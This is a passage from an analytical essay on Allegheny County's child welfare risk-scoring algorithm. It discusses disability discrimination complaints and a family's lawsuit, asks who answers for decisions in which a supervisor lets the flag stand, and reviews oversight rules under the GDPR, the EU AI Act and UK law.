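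The county's rule dates from at least 2017, when the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that the county kept scores from investigators to avoid biasing them. Two years later the Allegheny County Department of Human Services repeated that only screeners and their supervisors had access, though it was considering a change. Someone at the hotline could still have mentioned a score to a colleague despite the rule. The caseworker may also have meant some other assessment, or guessed. By 2021 the hotline's software labelled flagged reports "high-risk protocol", which resembles the reported words, but a caseworker might call a family high-risk without having heard of the label.

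The score may not have mattered much at the start. A report about a child this young leads to a home visit before the screening decision, and a malnourished baby in hospital would worry most screeners whatever score they saw. The case is therefore weak evidence that the AFST caused a wrongful investigation, though it is better evidence that a family can find out very little about the tool's part in one.

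### The disability complaints

In October 2022 Frank filed a complaint with the US Justice Department alleging disability discrimination against the Hackneys. She also filed or helped with two other families' complaints, which involved mental health conditions and recovery from addiction. Associated Press' *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* reported in January 2023 that the department's civil rights lawyers had urged people to complain. The county said at the time that it had heard nothing from the department. According to Frank, a formal investigation began in February 2023. The Justice Department declined to comment and has published no finding. In April 2026 NCCPR did not know whether the investigation was still going on, but doubted it.

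The complaints concern the data behind the score. At various times the AFST has used diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, and whether anyone in the household received a federal disability benefit. The Associated Press's *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities* cites an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which found that a family's use of county mental health and similar services could add up to three points to a child's score. Three points can raise a score from 15 to 18, which makes investigation the default.

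The county replied that such data predict the outcome and that parents with disabilities may need extra support. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, told ABA Journal that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment that ignores parents' mental health and substance use.

Both replies may be correct and still not answer the objection. The AFST predicts removal from home, and American agencies have a long record of removing children from disabled parents. A 2012 federal report put the rate of lost custody as high as 80% for parents with psychiatric or intellectual disabilities. Traci LaLiberte, a specialist in child welfare and disability, told the Associated Press that there is no evidence that people with disabilities harm their children more often than others do. If she is right, a disability can raise a score because of how officials react to it. The supervisor's power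 to lift a flag is a poor safeguard against this, because hotline staff mostly don't know which data the model uses, and a supervisor can't discount three points without knowing the model added them.

### The lawsuit in late 2026

The Hackneys sued in February 2024. According to WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter*, the defendants are the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors. The suit alleges that they gave courts false and misleading evidence, suppressed favourable reports on the couple, kept the couple from getting services that the county demanded, and conspired to give the child to parents without disabilities. The county does not comment on pending cases. WPXI also reported that the foster parents had adopted the girl, but Ward reported about a week after the filing that a hearing on permanent custody was still to come.

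The defendants asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, arguing that they could not be sued for these actions. The judge refused on 31 March 2026, as WPXI's *Federal judge clears family’s federal lawsuit against Allegheny County CYF* reports. This ruling, the latest reported, lets the case continue but does not establish that any of the allegations are true.

A court may not examine the algorithm, although NCCPR predicts that the algorithm will in effect be on trial too unless the parties settle. The reported claims are about what staff did after the county had decided to investigate, so a court could rule on all of them without learning the risk score.

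### Four candidates for blame

Suppose the county investigates a family needlessly because nobody lifted the flag. Four people or groups had a hand in it.

| | What they control | What they may not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screener | The people named on the report, the first ratings of risk and safety, the recommendation | Why the score is high |
| Supervisor | Whether the county investigates | Why the score is high, and what the caller said beyond the screener's notes |
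| Agency leaders | The threshold, the default, training and staffing | Anything about this family |
| Developers | The outcome the model predicts and the data it uses | Anything about this family, or how staff treat the score |

The supervisor is the natural person to ask about a single bad decision, since the supervisor could have stopped it. A screener should answer for a careless record or a doubt she didn't voice, but not for a supervisor's refusal to override the score. If most supervisors would have left the same flag in place, the cause is probably the threshold or the default, which the agency's leaders chose.

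American civil rights law divides responsibility in roughly the same way. A county is liable for its own policies and customs, but not automatically for an employee's wrongdoing. Supervisors are liable for what they did themselves, not merely for being in charge. A threshold is a policy, and a supervisor's signature on an override, or on a refusal to override, is evidence of personal involvement. That evidence helps a family that sues, but signing also gives a supervisor another reason to let the default stand.

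In public, each party tends to point to another as responsible. The county told the Associated Press that hotline workers can always override the tool, though only supervisors can close a flagged report. Putnam-Hornstein called the tool "advisory only", but that description fits a score with a default attached less well than it fits most scores. When reporters asked how the Allegheny algorithm worked, its developers deferred to the county. Officials at three other child welfare agencies referred detailed questions about their own tools to the outside developers. The head of the Los Angeles department said the workings of its algorithm were beyond the department's expertise.

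### A signature for closing, none for investigating

A supervisor-only override should make it easier to say who decided. When an Allegheny supervisor overrides a flag, the file records the supervisor's name and written reason, and the county says it reviews overrides. If the child comes to harm, an inquiry can ask the supervisor to justify that reason.

That clarity comes only with closures. If the supervisor leaves the flag alone, the default stands and the rule requires no explanation. The supervisor might have read everything and agreed with the score, heard the screener's objection and rejected it, or, between two phone calls, confirmed a pre-filled choice. The county makes more than 80 screening decisions a day, so the last is plausible. A family that wants to know why an investigator came may find that nobody wrote down a reason.

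The screener may have heard hesitation or spite in the caller's voice but can't close the report. The supervisor, who can, usually has only the screener's account of the call. The screener can truthfully say that closing the report was someone else's job, and the supervisor can say the same about listening to the caller. When the protocol sets a default, both can also say they followed it, much as a bail recommendation seems to protect a judge from blame.

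The county could fix most of this by requiring a sentence or two from the supervisor whenever a screener disagrees with a flag, giving the reason for keeping the flag as well as for removing it. This would add little work, because it would apply only to contested flags, and it would give the family's lawyer or a judge a human reason to examine.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the system and of whoever designed it.

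One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators in the control room shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, when the reactor was losing it. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, and had kept the reactor running. Elish argues that the story left out the people who had built the room and run the plant, though she does not claim that the operators made no mistakes.

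The hotline came close to such a case during the glitch that made many AFST scores too low. If a screener had recommended closing a report with a falsely low score and the child had died, a reporter would have asked why the screener missed the danger, and people might not have asked about the software for a long time. Staff could open the original files, so they had more information than the operators at Three Mile Island, but they had no reason to suspect the scores were wrong.

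Elish's term "crumple zone" applies to people with limited control, so it fits screeners better than supervisors. A screener who can't close a flagged report has very little control. A supervisor with full discretion isn't a crumple zone just because they have to answer for how they use it. The term would fit supervisors if the county held them to an unspoken quota of overrides, as some of its staff believed, and then blamed them for the resulting investigations.

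The Hackneys' lawsuit names six frontline staff and supervisors as defendants and no developer. That resembles a crumple zone, but if the investigators never saw a score, the suit holds them to account for their own decisions. And if the caseworker did mention the machine, blame was moving from an official to the software, the opposite of what Elish describes. A family can meet both evasions in one case, with the agency saying that its staff decide and the staff member saying that the machine decided.

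### Green's case against human oversight

Green attributes this confusion to the policies themselves. The 41 he reviewed take three approaches. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that a person keeps discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He finds that none of these reliably works. An agency can satisfy the first by having someone approve the algorithm's output without scrutiny. The second depends on people being able to tell a good recommendation from a bad one, and he reads the research as showing that they mostly can't. The third usually requires that people have authority to override the algorithm, understand it, and remain independent of it. He argues that each of these requirements either fails to improve decisions or is very hard to meet.

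Green's second and more serious charge is that a policy that doesn't work can still reassure people, so an agency can adopt a tool that nobody would accept without a human check, and then blame the human. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies that sold the system more responsible than the detective.

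He finds the same problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, and upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and the judge's freedom to ignore it isn't enough to justify those changes.

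Green wants the agency to bear the burden of proof before it adopts a tool. It would first write a public justification and show that the tool crosses no "red line", such as facial recognition by police, which he would ban. It would then weigh how far the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If people will work with the tool, the agency would test how they use it in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and plan how to monitor it in use. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

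Allegheny did some of this. It held public meetings, invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU, commissioned an ethical review before the launch, and paid for two evaluations. But the county did not need the consent of those it invited to comment, and its account of its preparations mentions no trial of how screeners would respond to the trigger. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says it decided against a randomised trial mainly for practical reasons. Green lists written justification and supervisor approval of overrides among the safeguards that researchers still need to evaluate. Years later, no trial has isolated the effect of these safeguards on a hotline.

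Parts of Green's argument have good answers. He points out that agencies praise an algorithm for outperforming people and then rely on people to catch its mistakes. This is awkward but not contradictory, because a screener who can't weigh a hundred records consistently may still be good at noticing that the father whose record raised the score is in jail. Green himself would allow an algorithm in such decisions where rigorous research shows a benefit. Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial, in which children did better when staff had the score, is the kind of evidence he asks for.

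He also says an agency that needs many overrides should fix its algorithm or drop it. But Allegheny's supervisors often overrode a flag because an investigation was the wrong response to a real risk, and no list of variables will include every reason a visit would be pointless.

He also places the burden of proof unevenly, on the new tool and not on the practice it replaces, though Dare and Gambrill insisted on comparing the two. An agency that waited for laboratory results would have kept making its old mistakes, and a laboratory can't reproduce a supervisor who thinks somebody is counting overrides. An agency would often learn more from a limited, randomised launch.

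Green's argument about blame is stronger than his argument about people's ability to oversee algorithms. Even if human oversight were perfect, the agency's leaders would still be responsible for the threshold, and a supervisor's signature shouldn't excuse them. But someone must also explain to each family why an investigator visited, and public approval of the tool doesn't provide that explanation.

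### What people have to answer for

Accountability can also change how carefully people check a machine, depending on what they have to answer for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulator with an automated aid that sometimes gave a wrong instruction or missed a problem. Students who were told they would have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions followed fewer wrong instructions and overlooked fewer of the problems the aid had missed.

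In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional airline pilots made no significant difference. Professionals may already feel accountable before an experiment begins, so imposing accountability may have little further effect. The pilots who already felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But they may simply have been more careful people, so the finding doesn't show that an employer can make people feel accountable.

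Neither study involved child protection, and a cockpit instrument is right or wrong in a way that a two-year forecast isn't. Still, the student experiment suggests a fault in Allegheny's monthly meetings, where staff felt they had to answer for how often they departed from the score. The students improved when they had to answer for whether they were right. The county could copy that by reviewing a sample of flags that supervisors lifted and a sample that they left in place, and asking about the quality of each decision.

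Adding a second person may not help by itself. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, describes a flight simulation in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people flying alone. Participants who were taught about automation bias and told to verify the system did better. A supervisor and a screener looking at the same score are a little like such a crew. They have an advantage if the supervisor forms a view before seeing the score, but the AFST locks in only the screener's ratings.

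### When a score is already the decision

European and British law have tried to define when human involvement in a decision counts. These rules don't bind Allegheny County, and no court has applied them to a hotline like the county's, so the comparisons below are analysis rather than settled law.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that this didn't apply to it because it only calculated the probability that somebody would repay a loan, and a bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German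 court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The judges also worried about a gap in protection, since SCHUFA could say it decided nothing and the bank could say it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling closes part of the loophole Green had described a year earlier.

This test depends on how heavily people rely on the score in practice, so a supervisor-only override doesn't settle the matter. A lawyer for the county could argue that staff who close four in ten flagged reports don't draw strongly on the flag. A lawyer for a family could answer that the average is irrelevant if the screener in this case wanted to close the report and the supervisor refused because of the protocol. A family could argue heavy reliance much more easily against VioGén if Spanish police still keep the risk level it computes about 95% of the time, though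 a separate EU directive covers police data.

The ruling concerned contracts, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to cover an investigation. It might well, because an official visit that can end in a child's removal is at least as significant as a refused loan. The family could then ask for information about the logic behind the score. The Hackneys have no such information, and the ACLU knows of no American agency that tells parents or their lawyers the score.

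### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies and agencies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

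The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk. As enacted, the law also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in service comply, unless the design changes significantly.

Allegheny's supervisors would meet the requirement for authority, since they can reverse the default in either direction. It is less clear that they understand the model well enough, because the county deliberately told staff little about it. An agency subject to Article 14 would find it hard to justify withholding this information from the people it relied on to spot the model's errors. The article doesn't require every worker to have the power to override, so reserving it for supervisors seems permissible. A one-way rule like VioGén's seems less likely to comply, because officers can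 raise a risk level but can't lower one that is too high.

The Act might not cover a child abuse hotline, because its list doesn't name child protection. The list does include police tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which closely describes VioGén, and tools that decide who is eligible for public benefits and services.

Article 14 also requires, with some exceptions, that two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, before anyone acts on it. The EU thus requires a second person for following the system's output, while Allegheny's high-risk default requires one for departing from it. The EU rule makes sense where a false match can put an innocent person in a cell, and the county's makes sense where a missed warning can leave a child in danger. But a needless investigation is also a harm, and Allegheny's rule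 doesn't require anyone to confirm independently that a flagged case warrants one.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

In February 2026, new provisions under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of the GDPR rule. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, as the AFST does.

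The word "taking" points to the supervisor, who has the power to decide. A screener's careful notes don't make the human involvement meaningful if the supervisor never reads them. A supervisor who reads the notes, hears the screener's objection and is willing to close the report should pass the test, even if the flag stands. One who confirms the pre-filled choice in a few seconds probably should not. The same hotline could therefore pass on one report and fail on the next. A written policy giving supervisors full discretion is relevant evidence, but a regulator would also want to know how long they spend, what they read, and how often they change the default.

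Failing the test doesn't necessarily make the decision unlawful. The 2025 Act allows many solely automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them respond, ask for a human to step in, and contest the result. The rules are much stricter if the decision draws on sensitive data, including health information. A British council whose hotline score used parents' diagnoses would face those stricter rules, so it would rely heavily on showing that its supervisors had really made the decisions. For a contested flag, the best evidence would be the supervisor's written reason for sending an investigator anyway, but Allegheny's rule doesn't require one.
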